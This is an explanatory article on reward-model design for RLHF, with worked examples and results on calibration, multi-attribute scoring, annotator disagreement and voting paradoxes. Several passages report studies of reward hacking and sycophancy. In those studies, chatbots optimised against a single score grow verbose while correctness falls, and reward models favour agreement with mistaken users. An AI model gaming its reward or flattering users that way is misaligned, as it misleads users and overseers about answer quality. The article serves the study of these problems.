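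A well-calibrated reward model can give scores with low variance. If judges are nearly indifferent between all the answers to a prompt, the model scores those answers nearly equally, and training on that prompt is slow. An overconfident reward model would speed up training, but the chatbot would be learning preferences that the judges barely have.

### Penalties for uncertain scores

One response to overoptimisation is to lower an answer's score when the reward model is unsure of it. Hahami and colleagues propose replacing the single score with a distribution of plausible scores, for example from several reward models. If the distribution is normal with mean μ and variance v, the chatbot's reward becomes:

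adjusted score = μ − v / (2β)

Suppose five reward models score answer A at 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2, while all five score answer B at 1.5. The variance is 5 for A and zero for B. Earlier methods took the average or the lowest score, and they can disagree about which answer is better:

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.0 | 1.5 | A |
| Lowest score | −2.0 | 1.5 | B |
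| Variance penalty, β = 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | B |
| Variance penalty, β = 10 | 1.75 | 1.5 | A |

Hahami and colleagues show that all these rules are limits or approximations of one formula, −β · log(average of e^(−score/β)). It approaches the average score when β is large and the lowest score when β is small. The variance penalty is exact only when the scores are normally distributed, and can be far off when they are not. With β = 0.1, the penalty would give answer A a score of −23, although none of the five reward models scored it below −2. The full formula gives about −1.8.

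The penalty depends on a good estimate of uncertainty. An ordinary reward model gives only one score, so the developer has to train several or add a component that estimates a range. The variance must also be calibrated, so that it is large where the scores are likely to be wrong. Reward models trained on similar data can all make the same mistake, in which case their scores agree and the penalty disappears. The estimate is unreliable with few reward models; with five, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71% of the true variance. Each reward model has its own arbitrary offset on every prompt, so the developer should subtract each model's average for the prompt before measuring how much the scores differ.

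Hahami and colleagues present only theory. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) tests a related method, which estimates uncertainty with conformal prediction, a technique that uses a reward model's errors on held-out data to set the width of a range around each new score. Answers with uncertain scores then count for less in training. On three preference datasets, the method identified reliable scores better than competing methods did, but most of the tests did not involve training a chatbot. Standard conformal guarantees assume that new answers resemble the held-out ones, but a chatbot's answers become less like them during training.

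## Which qualities of an answer can one score miss?

Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. One answer is accurate but curt, and the other is friendly but wrong. A judge who picks the first may value accuracy, or may just like short answers. A judge who picks the second may care more about tone, or may not have noticed the mistake. The label records which answer won but not why, so a reward model can fit it using any criterion that favors the winner.

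More labels don't solve this if good qualities tend to occur together. Suppose a reward model rates answers on accuracy and friendliness only:

margin = a · (difference in accuracy) + b · (difference in friendliness)

Suppose also that in every training pair, one answer is a point more accurate and a point friendlier than the other, and wins 80% of the time. Then a + b must be about 1.4, but the labels don't determine either one separately. The last column shows what three possible reward models predict when one answer is a point more accurate and the other is a point friendlier.

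| a | b | Better answer wins (training pairs) | Curt, accurate answer beats friendly, wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 80% | 50% |
| 0 | 1.4 | 80% | 20% |

All three are perfectly calibrated on the training pairs, and a million more pairs of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them. Lamparth and colleagues point out that, in general, preference data can leave a spurious feature indistinguishable from one that matters. Pairs in which the qualities conflict, like the two answers about rice, help separate them.

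### What one number can represent

*A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* (Paunova, 2025), a survey of methods for training on several goals at once, says that no single number can capture trade-offs between goals without an implicit and often unintended ranking of them. The ranking is unavoidable, but it can be deliberate, and one number can represent very complicated rankings.

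A single score can represent any consistent ordering of answers, meaning one in which A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. This includes orderings with strict priorities. If safety and helpfulness are whole numbers from 0 to 9, the score 10 · safety + helpfulness always ranks the safer answer first and uses helpfulness only to break ties. The weights can also change with the prompt, because a reward model takes both the prompt and the answer as input. For example, accuracy can count most for a tax question and kindness for a message of condolence.

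Inconsistent orderings are a real limit. Suppose a judge prefers whichever answer is better on at least two of three qualities:

| Answer | Accuracy | Tone | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

If a judge prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can match those preferences. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) mentions such cycles as a weakness of the Bradley-Terry model. But the paper's reward model rates many qualities and then adds the ratings into one score, so it can't represent a cycle either.

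The Bradley-Terry model also restricts how strong preferences can be. If judges prefer A to B 80% of the time and B to C 80% of the time, the score margins add up to 2.8, so the model must predict that they prefer A to C 94% of the time, even if the judges' actual rate is different.

A single score always loses the ratings for each quality. If accuracy and friendliness count equally, an answer rated 5 for accuracy and 1 for friendliness gets the same average as one with those ratings reversed. A developer who sees only the average can't tell which answer is inaccurate.

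### Length, jargon and vagueness

Length is the best-known example of an overweighted quality. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report nine public reward models' results on RM-Bench, which varies the style of the right and wrong answers. The models chose correctly 81% to 90% of the time when the right answer was detailed and the wrong one brief. When the brief answer was the right one, their accuracy fell to 44% to 56%, about the same as guessing.

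Some newer reward models are biased against long answers. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on school maths problems. For each problem, a small chatbot wrote a correct answer and a wrong one, averaging 171 and 184 words, and then padded the correct answer to an average of 477 words. The oldest reward model, from 2023, did no better than chance on the unpadded answers but usually scored the padded correct answer above the wrong one. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. Preferring short answers can be reasonable, but here the preference sometimes outweighed correctness.

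A correction can also look successful when it isn't. Lamparth and colleagues applied a published length correction to five reward models. With all prompts pooled, the average correlation between length and score fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt in a set of general chat requests, the four recent models all favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them this preference was stronger than any length preference they had before. The correlation within each prompt is the relevant one for best-of-N, which compares answers to the same prompt.

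*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested length and four other features: list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite them again without it, so that the two versions differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the version that each of four reward models scored higher.

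The reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs on average. Disagreement was lowest for lists, at about 15%, because people liked lists too. For jargon and vagueness it was over 50%, which is worse than chance. With 100 pairs per feature, each figure could be off by several percentage points, but sampling error can't explain the gap between lists and the other two features.

The reward models' preference for jargon may come from their training data. When only one of two answers in the data contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. In ordinary answers, jargon probably goes along with expertise, so judges may have been rewarding the expertise. The reward models learned to favor the jargon itself, which the controlled pairs revealed by varying only the jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues then fine-tuned the reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated version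 loses. Average disagreement fell to 32.5%, but most of it remained.

### Agreement with the user

Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it flatters users or agrees with them when they are wrong. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favor agreement with a mistaken user. They took questions that each reward model got right, added the user's suggested answer to the prompt, and recorded how often the model then scored that answer highest.

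| Reward model | Agrees when the user is wrong | Agrees when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 58% | Almost 100% |
| DeBERTa model from 2023 | 63% | 60% |

Ideally, the first column would be 0% and the second 100%. The DeBERTa model follows the user about equally often whether the hint is wrong or correct. Deference cannot explain why figures in the second column fall below 100%, because a correct hint should never make a reward model abandon a correct answer. Some of the weaker models' original successes were probably lucky guesses that any change to the prompt could undo. The figures for those models may therefore overstate how much they defer to users.

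Fein and colleagues' correction for the bias against hedged answers also reduced length bias, but it didn't work for agreement with the user. Whenever the models agreed less with wrong users, they also agreed less with right ones or got worse in some other way. Agreement is a useful sign of quality if the user is usually right, so a reward model can't ignore it and has to be able to tell whether the user is right.

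Flattery follows a different pattern from agreement about facts. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people and reward models both chose the flattering version about half the time, while general language models used as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. A developer who replaces human labels with AI feedback may therefore add a bias that the human labels didn't have.

Correcting for length might also make a chatbot agree with its users more or less, and it's hard to predict which. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) examined 1,200 answers from Google's Gemini models and found that longer answers scored as more sycophantic. The correlation was 0.18 overall and above 0.5 when users appealed to authority or proposed something unethical. It was negative when users wanted their egos flattered, because the most sycophantic replies were short and effusive. The researchers couldn't tell whether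 long answers contained more flattery or the judges simply scored them higher.

Lamparth and colleagues found the reverse in 14,375 answers to Reddit users who had described a personal conflict and whom other users had judged to be at fault. Answers that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter. A length penalty could encourage sycophancy in one setting and discourage it in another. The penalty had no clear effect on sycophancy in the experiment where it made a small chatbot overconfident.

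### Errors that raters overlook

A reward model can also miss a quality because the judges missed it. Suppose judges compare an accurate answer with a friendlier one that contains a factual error. If 40% notice the error and choose the accurate answer, and the other 60% choose the friendlier one, a perfectly calibrated reward model will score the friendlier answer higher.

When judges usually miss an error, majority voting makes it even less likely to be caught. If three judges each have an independent 40% chance of noticing the error, there is only a 35% chance that at least two will notice it. Asking the same judges for a separate correctness rating won't help much either, because those who miss the error will rate the answer as correct. They need more time, more expertise or a reference answer.

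Measuring how often this happens is hard because it requires a second, better-informed judgement of each answer, which ordinary preference datasets don't include. Vague answers may benefit in a similar way. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that judges penalise vague claims less because such claims are harder to disprove.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Some qualities, such as helpfulness and safety, conflict on some requests but not on others. A full answer to a question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix is both helpful and safe, but a full answer to a question about how to make a poisonous gas is harmful, and a refusal is better. A reward model trained mostly on the first kind of request may reward detailed answers to the second, and one trained mostly on the second may reward refusing both.

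Meta trained two reward models for Llama 2, its 2023 family of chatbots, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Its researchers argued that the two goals sometimes conflict, which makes it hard for one reward model to do well on both. During reinforcement learning, the chatbot received the safety score if Meta had marked the prompt as risky or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise it received the helpfulness score.

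So Llama 2 still learned from one number per answer. A single reward model could in principle represent the same rule, since it also reads the prompt, but Meta argued that the rule is hard to learn from mixed labels. That argument is somewhat weaker now than in 2023, because the single-score model that led RewardBench 2 overall was also nearly the best on safety.

Safe RLHF, a later method that Paunova describes, also separates the two goals but adjusts their relative weight automatically. It looks for the most helpful chatbot whose average harm stays below a limit, using this reward:

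reward = helpfulness − λ · harm

Training raises λ whenever average harm exceeds the limit. Suppose a full answer has helpfulness 5 and harm 2, and a cautious one has helpfulness 3 and harm 0. The full answer scores higher if λ is below 1, and the cautious one does if λ is above 1. The developer sets the limit instead of λ. A limit on average harm still allows a few very harmful answers if the rest are harmless enough, although Paunova says that methods of this kind guarantee safety.

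### Reward models with many outputs

Wang and colleagues introduced ArmoRM, which rates 19 attributes, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They trained it on ratings of individual answers instead of preference pairs, which keeps the information a win-or-loss label discards about how much better one answer is than another.

They built it in three steps. First, they froze an existing Bradley-Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters and fitted a linear layer that predicts the 19 ratings. Next, they corrected for length, because most of the attributes correlated strongly with verbosity. They subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute's score, choosing the multiple so that the adjusted score no longer correlated with verbosity on a reference dataset. This correction pools answers to different prompts, so a length bias could remain among answers to the same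 prompt.

Finally, they trained a small network, called a gating network, that reads the prompt and gives each attribute a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1:

score = Σ weight_i(prompt) · corrected rating_i(prompt, answer)

Suppose one answer scores 5 for accuracy and 1 for kindness, and another scores 2 for accuracy and 5 for kindness. If the gating network weights accuracy at 0.8 and kindness at 0.2 for a maths question, the first answer wins by 4.2 to 2.6. If it swaps those weights for a message of condolence, the second wins by 4.4 to 1.8.

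The gating network learns its weights from ordinary preference pairs, which again don't record why an answer won. This is less of a problem here because the ratings have already defined each attribute, so the network only has to learn the weights.

On the original RewardBench in 2024, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model it started from and 89.3 for a reward model with 340 billion parameters. Most of the gain over the Bradley-Terry model came from difficult chat (65.1 to 76.8) and reasoning (86.4 to 97.3), while ordinary chat fell from 99.4 to 96.9. The comparison doesn't show that the attributes caused the gain, because the extra training data could account for some or all of it. According to Zhang and colleagues, ArmoRM learned from about 585,000 rated examples, and its gating network from about a million more.

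*Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a more specialised design, a medical reward model that takes a description of one quality along with the question and answer, and scores only that quality. They argue that priorities depend on the setting, such as recognising urgency in an emergency or giving complete follow-up advice for a chronic illness. Training with this method raised a 32-billion-parameter chatbot's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, by 45% to 62.7. But the method also includes new training data and ordinary fine-tuning, so we can't tell from this result how much the separate scores contributed.

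*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* tries to find the separate qualities from ordinary preference labels, which avoids the cost of rating each quality. It explains the labels with hidden factors that can only add to the score, and pushes most of these factors towards zero for any given answer. However, the factors have no preset meanings, so a developer has to work out afterwards whether a factor stands for accuracy, length or a mixture.

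### Learning from pairs and ratings together

Zhang and colleagues combined the two kinds of training in work later published at ICLR 2026. Their reward model is a single network with several outputs. They trained one output to give an ordinary score, using preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss, and the others to predict ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Both losses shape the same internal representation, so training on the ratings can improve the ordinary score even if the developer later ignores the rating outputs.

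The first test measured accuracy on familiar data and under distribution shift. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each reward model, built on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, ranked correctly. The training pairs come from Unified-Feedback, and the other two benchmarks contain data unfamiliar to the models. GRM is an earlier method that also trains the reward model to keep generating text.

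| Training pairs | Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Ensemble of three | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.8 | 79.6 | 73.4 |
| 400,000 | Joint training | 76.0 | 83.2 | 73.4 |
| 40,000 | Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Ensemble of three | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
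| 40,000 | GRM | 71.3 | 75.1 | 72.8 |
| 40,000 | Joint training | 72.9 | 77.4 | 73.0 |

Joint training beat the ordinary reward model on every dataset, with its largest lead on HHH-Alignment. On MT-Bench, its lead was no larger than on in-distribution data, and the ensemble slightly outperformed it with 400,000 pairs. The ratings clearly helped, but they didn't always help more under distribution shift.

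The joint model was also trained on about 20,000 human-rated answers that the other models weren't. A smaller test controls for this by using ratings only for answers already in the preference pairs. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the ordinary score's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 65.8% to 69.6%. The ratings therefore seem to contain information that the win-or-loss labels don't.

Zhang and colleagues then optimised a small chatbot against each reward model, using prompts from a different source than the reward model's training data. They measured quality with a larger reward model. With best-of-N, they sampled up to 405 answers per prompt. As N grew, the answers GRM chose got worse by this measure, while those the joint model chose kept improving. In reinforcement learning, a method that separates only length from quality made the chatbot worse, and joint training again did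 best. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral base, the ordinary reward model and GRM showed no clear reward hacking, so the risk of it may be greatest for small reward models.

The rating outputs suggest what went wrong with the ordinary reward model. As the chatbot's reward rose, its ratings for complexity and verbosity went up, but those for helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. With the joint model, all five rose. This is direct evidence that optimising one score can sacrifice the qualities that matter most, though the joint model supplied the ratings and may have favoured the chatbot trained with it.

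In another test, GPT-4o compared chatbots trained on familiar prompts. It chose the one trained with the joint model over the one trained with the ordinary reward model 71% to 76% of the time. The researchers had set the penalty for drift to zero, which makes reward hacking easier, so the advantage might be smaller in ordinary training.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that the average attribute rating can't fall below a line that rises with the ordinary score:

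average rating ≥ c · score − ε

A higher score guarantees only a higher minimum, not a higher average. The average can also rise while correctness falls, if verbosity rises enough. The proof assumes that ratings and preferences agree overall, so it gives little assurance when they conflict.

### When ratings are scarce

Large collections of attribute ratings are rare, and Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes reward models trained only on ratings weak. When they averaged the scores of a separate preference model and a separate rating model, best-of-N gave worse results than the preference model alone. Their RewardBench results, however, depend heavily on the base model:

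| Base model | Preference pairs | Ratings | Pairs only | Ratings only | Joint: ordinary score | Joint: average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 | 240,000 from AI | 68.2 | 50.6 | 72.8 | 63.6 |
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 | 20,000 from people | 64.2 | 55.8 | 71.0 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 400,000 | 240,000 from AI | 76.3 | 76.3 | 79.8 | 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 40,000 | 20,000 from people | 68.5 | 66.0 | 77.8 | 79.9 |

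With Gemma, the rating models were much worse than the preference models, and one was close to guessing. With Mistral, they matched the preference models in one case and were less than three points behind in the other. Zhang and colleagues cite the Gemma results as evidence that a few human ratings are better than many AI ratings, but with Mistral the AI ratings did better by ten points. The more reliable finding is that joint training improved on both kinds of separate model in nearly every case.

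### Separate safety rules

Safety has many parts, and *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores ten of them separately, including privacy, toxic language and discrimination. A large language model rated each answer in about 70,000 preference pairs on all ten, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the ratings.

The method weights each rule by the entropy H of its ratings, which is high if the ratings are spread evenly over the scale and low if they cluster on a few values. Rules with higher entropy were worse at picking the answer that people preferred, with a correlation of −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on another, though there were only ten rules. Each rule's weight is therefore proportional to e^(−H/2). If there are only two rules, with entropies of 0.5 and 1.5, they get about 62% and 38% of the weight.

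Li and colleagues rated answers on ten rules and gave more weight to rules whose ratings had lower entropy, meaning they were less evenly spread. They report that this beat equal weights and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on the safety part of RewardBench. They argue that evenly spread ratings resemble random guesses, but a good rule could also produce them if the answers really varied that much. A rule that gave every answer full marks would have zero entropy and get the largest weight, even though it couldn't tell any two answers apart. Entropy worked as a sign of reliability for these ten rules, but a developer should check it against human preferences before using it on others. The weights are also the same for every prompt, so privacy counts as much in a question about explosives as in one about someone's address.

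### Training still needs one number

A defender of the single score can reply that all these designs eventually combine their scores into one, so somebody must decide how to weigh accuracy against friendliness. Once the weights are fixed, a chatbot trained on the weighted sum of 19 scores learns the same thing it would learn from a single reward model that gave the same totals.

Using the default weights is also a choice. Verbosity and complexity each make up a fifth of Zhang and colleagues' average rating, so it rewards long, complicated answers. Jin and colleagues weight every sub-category of medical quality equally by default, although they argue that priorities vary.

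Choosing weights isn't the only decision, because a weighted sum is just one way to combine scores. Suppose three answers have these ratings:

| Answer | Accuracy | Kindness | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

No weights that add up to 1 make C the winner, because C always scores 4 and either A or B scores at least 5. Multiplying the ratings does make C win, because a zero on either quality makes the whole score zero. Since both rules produce a single score, the balanced answer loses because of the weighted sum, not because the ratings are combined into one number.

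Separate scores still make faults easier to find and correct. Wang and colleagues give the example of a score that is based 40% on helpfulness and 60% on length. A developer who saw this breakdown would immediately notice the length bias. The developer could then change the weights without collecting new labels, but would need to retrain the chatbot.

Some methods can change the balance between qualities without retraining. Paunova describes one, Rewarded Soups, which trains a separate chatbot for each quality and then takes a weighted average of their parameters. Changing the weights changes the balance, so the developer can wait to choose them until someone uses the chatbot.

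## Can one score stand for people who disagree?

Two people who judge the same pair of chatbot answers often choose differently. In the RLHF projects that Casper and colleagues cite, agreement was no higher than 77%. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement of about 63% for Anthropic's widely used dataset of helpful and harmless chat, and substantial disagreement among annotators in the newer HelpSteer3 dataset even after careful filtering.

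These agreement rates are harder to interpret than they look, because two annotators guessing at random would agree half the time. If annotators split 75–25 on every pair in a dataset, two chosen at random would agree on about 63% of pairs. The same rate would result if all annotators chose the same answer on a quarter of the pairs and guessed on the rest.

Halpern and colleagues report a different measure, the average share of annotators who sided with the majority. This share can't fall below 50%, and it is high by chance alone when only a few people judge each pair. The last column gives the share that coin flips would produce.

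| Dataset | Annotators per pair | Average majority share | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4.0 | 63% | About 69% |
| HelpSteer2 | 3.5 | 74% | 69% to 75% |
| Reddit TL;DR (summaries) | 7.6 | 84% | About 65% |

Annotators share a standard for summaries, but on HelpSteer2 they agree only about as often as chance would predict. Agreement on MultiPref is below chance, probably because of how the researchers chose pairs or counted ties.

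### Taste or error?

Judges may disagree because their tastes differ, as when one wants detail and another wants a short answer, or because one of them makes an error, such as missing a factual mistake. Agreement rates can't separate these causes. Asking the same people to judge the same pairs again would help, because tastes mostly stay the same from one day to the next, while careless choices change.

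*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) provides indirect evidence. It studies hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judge's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the judge's income or the instructions they received. Its reward models give each answer a range of scores, and the paper uses the widths of these ranges to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from hidden context.

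They tried this on Anthropic's data, in which half the labels mark the more helpful answer and the other half mark the less harmful one. They attributed 11% of the variation to hidden context with the helpfulness labels alone, 23% with the harmlessness labels alone, and 47% with both pooled. Much of the apparent noise in a pooled dataset can therefore come from judges applying different standards. But another version of the method gave 37%, 47% and 59%, so only the increase from pooling is informative. The variation within one set of instructions could come from differences in taste, errors or both.

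### What training does to a 60–40 split

When 60% of judges prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, the best-fitting margin of ln(1.5), or about 0.41, still records the split.

Reinforcement learning then multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(0.41/β), or 1.5^(1/β). The table shows how often a chatbot writes A instead of B after this training if it started out writing A 50% or 10% of the time.

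| Penalty for drift (β) | Starting from 50% A | Starting from 10% A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 86% |

With a weak penalty, the 40% who prefer B almost never get it, which researchers call preference collapse. A β of 1 reproduces the judges' split only because the chatbot started out producing A and B equally often, so no single β is fair to everyone on every prompt. Best-of-N has a similar effect. With four samples from that same starting chatbot, the user gets A 94% of the time, because they get B only when all four samples are B.

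In this example, the minority's preference can be lost during optimisation, not in the reward model. The same score can produce a chatbot that reflects the judges' split or one that ignores two-fifths of them, depending on how hard the developer optimises.

### The MaxMin-RLHF theorem

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) try to prove that a single reward must fail some groups. They define the diversity between two groups as the total variation distance between their preferences. For one pair of answers, A and B, this is the difference between the fractions of the two groups that prefer A. If 90% of one group and 30% of the other prefer A, the diversity is 0.6.

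Their theorem sets a minimum for a group's alignment gap, which is the difference in score between the best possible chatbot for that group alone and the chatbot that the pooled reward produces. Both are scored by the group's own reward minus the penalty for drift. The minimum rises as the group's preferences become more unusual, as its share of the population shrinks and as β falls. The researchers first show that the distance between the pooled reward and a group's own reward is at least proportional to the share of people outside the group. With an 80–20 split, that minimum distance is four times as large for the minority as for the majority.

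The proof assumes unlimited data and rewards that are linear functions of a fixed set of features. It also assumes that one group differs from some second group by more than any third group does. If three groups differ from one another equally, the minimum is zero and the theorem gives no information.

Chakraborty and colleagues propose training the chatbot for whichever group of annotators is worst off. To form the groups, they start with several reward models and assign each annotator to the one that best predicts that annotator's choices. They retrain each reward model on its own annotators' labels and repeat both steps until the assignments stop changing. At each step of the chatbot's training, they find the group with the lowest average reward and update the chatbot to raise that group's reward.

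A weakness of this last comparison is that the zero level of each group's reward model is arbitrary. If one group's scores were all 10 points higher, the algorithm would probably never pick that group as the worst off. The developer therefore has to put the groups' scores on a common scale first, and pairwise labels contain no information about how to do this.

### Simulated majorities and minorities

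In a small test, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to write film reviews. Four-fifths of the simulated judges liked positive reviews and the rest liked short ones. Training with a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while the max-min method produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because each group was indifferent to what the other wanted, so one review could please both.

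A larger test used GPT-4 to play annotators from two groups with different preferences. The researchers trained one reward model on the pooled labels and varied the size of the groups:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy on majority's choices | Accuracy on minority's choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the damage came from the first step, from equal groups to 2:1. At 10:1, the reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than chance, so training a chatbot on it would push the chatbot away from what that group wanted.

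The researchers then trained chatbots and had GPT-4 compare them with the untrained version. The chatbot trained with the 10:1 reward model won 55% of comparisons by the majority's standard and 45% by the minority's. The max-min chatbot won 57.5% and 60%, respectively. With only 50 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about seven points, but two other pairs of groups showed the same pattern. In these tests, raising the minority's win rate did not measurably lower the majority's. Real groups may have tastes that conflict more sharply, and clustering was easy here because the 60 simulated users came from two cleanly separated groups.

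### Pooled labels rank answers by Borda count

A pooled reward sides with the majority when there are two answers, but may not when there are three or more. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training on pooled labels ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average share of the vote against each of the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair and a reward model flexible enough to assign any scores.

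Say that 60% of judges rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

A wins a majority against each alternative, but B gets the highest score. The fitted model predicts that 58% of judges prefer B to A, when only 40% do. Its predictions for the other two pairs are also off by 18 points. More labels of the same kind wouldn't help, because these scores are already the best fit.

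This result may not be bad. B is a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last, while 40% rank A last. A bigger concern is that A would outscore B if C were not in the dataset. The ranking of two answers therefore depends on which other answers the developer happened to collect.

Borda counts also give judges a reason to lie. If A's supporters falsely ranked B last, B's count would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, leaving A on top with 60%. This might matter when the judges are a company's customers and care about the outcome.

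### Strength of feeling

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which the problem is that some people care much more than others. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its users, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from poor families. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which slightly improves the answers for most users but seriously harms those who need the money.

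Votes can't reveal this, as an example with invented numbers shows. If mentioning the grant is worth 50 points to each of the 20% of users who are poorer students and takes one point from everyone else, the average user gains 9.2 points, even though 80% of the votes go against mentioning it. The votes would be the same if the mention were worth only two points to each poorer student, but the average user would then lose 0.4 points.

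The researchers prove more generally that no method that receives only the outcomes of comparisons can always rank answers by their average value to users. This limit comes from the labels, not from using one score. If users instead rated each answer on a common scale, a single reward model fitted to the ratings could learn the averages, but people who exaggerate would then count for more.

Bradley-Terry training on pooled preferences still ranks answers by average value, under mild conditions, if people's departures from the average follow the same distribution for every answer and are independent between answers. Opinions about the Pell Grant break this assumption because they vary far more than opinions about most advice.

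### When majorities go in a circle

Three people can each have consistent preferences and still produce a group preference that isn't. This is the Condorcet paradox, which dates from the eighteenth century:

| Judge | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Answer A beats answer B by two votes to one, B beats C by two to one, and C beats A by two to one. To match any one of these results, the winner's score must be ln(2), or about 0.69, above the loser's. But the margins from A to B to C and back to A always add up to zero, and matching all three results would require a total of about 2.08. A reward model fits these votes best by giving all three answers the same score, which predicts a 50–50 split in each comparison instead of the actual 67–33.

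Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, set a looser standard, requiring only that the score rank the majority's choice higher in every pair, whatever the margin. They prove that, barring ties, such a score exists if and only if the majority's preferences contain no cycle. The Borda example above has no cycle, so such a score exists (A highest, then B, then C), but Bradley-Terry training would not find it.

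Three answers can be ranked in six ways. Liu and colleagues randomly sampled the ways a population could divide among those six rankings, and about 6% of the samples produced a cycle. They also prove that, with at least three judges, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows.

That theorem is about random rankings, not rankings collected from annotators. In the more general of its two versions, each answer has a fixed weight, and a judge builds a ranking by repeatedly drawing from the remaining answers with probability proportional to weight. The chance that a judge ranks one answer above another is then the first answer's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley-Terry formula. A single score therefore fits the underlying population perfectly, and the cycles arise because a limited panel of judges is a noisy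 sample of it. The theorem is a good reason to distrust the majority verdicts of small panels, but a much weaker reason to think that populations hold preferences no single score can represent.

Even a single cycle among the answers also counts as a failure, including one among three poor answers that no developer would use. Choosing the best answer depends more on whether one answer beats each of the others. Liu and colleagues show that, in their model, such an answer also becomes unlikely to exist as the number of answers grows. With three judges, the probability is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of answers.

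They recommend Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative that needs no score. Developers train a model to predict the winner of each pair, then train the chatbot so that no rival chatbot could beat it in more than half of comparisons. With the three judges above, and no penalty for drift, the chatbot would give each answer a third of the time. But if one answer beats all the others, the chatbot gives only that answer, as it would with A in the 60–40 example. The method therefore protects minorities only where majorities conflict with one another.

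### Does a more discerning reward model make this worse?

A reward model can only give two answers different scores if its internal representation distinguishes them. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's avoidable loss into embedding loss, which comes from treating different answers as the same, and agreement cost, which comes from preferences that no set of scores can fit even when the model distinguishes the answers.

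Their example is a three-way cycle like the one above. If the representation can't distinguish A from C, the two must get the same score, and the model wrongly predicts an even split between them. If it can distinguish all three answers, this error disappears, but the preferences then form a cycle that no scores fit. The researchers prove that, as a representation becomes more detailed, a lower limit on embedding loss falls and a lower limit on agreement cost rises. They found the same pattern in synthetic data and in real data, including joke ratings and sushi rankings. The total of the two was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

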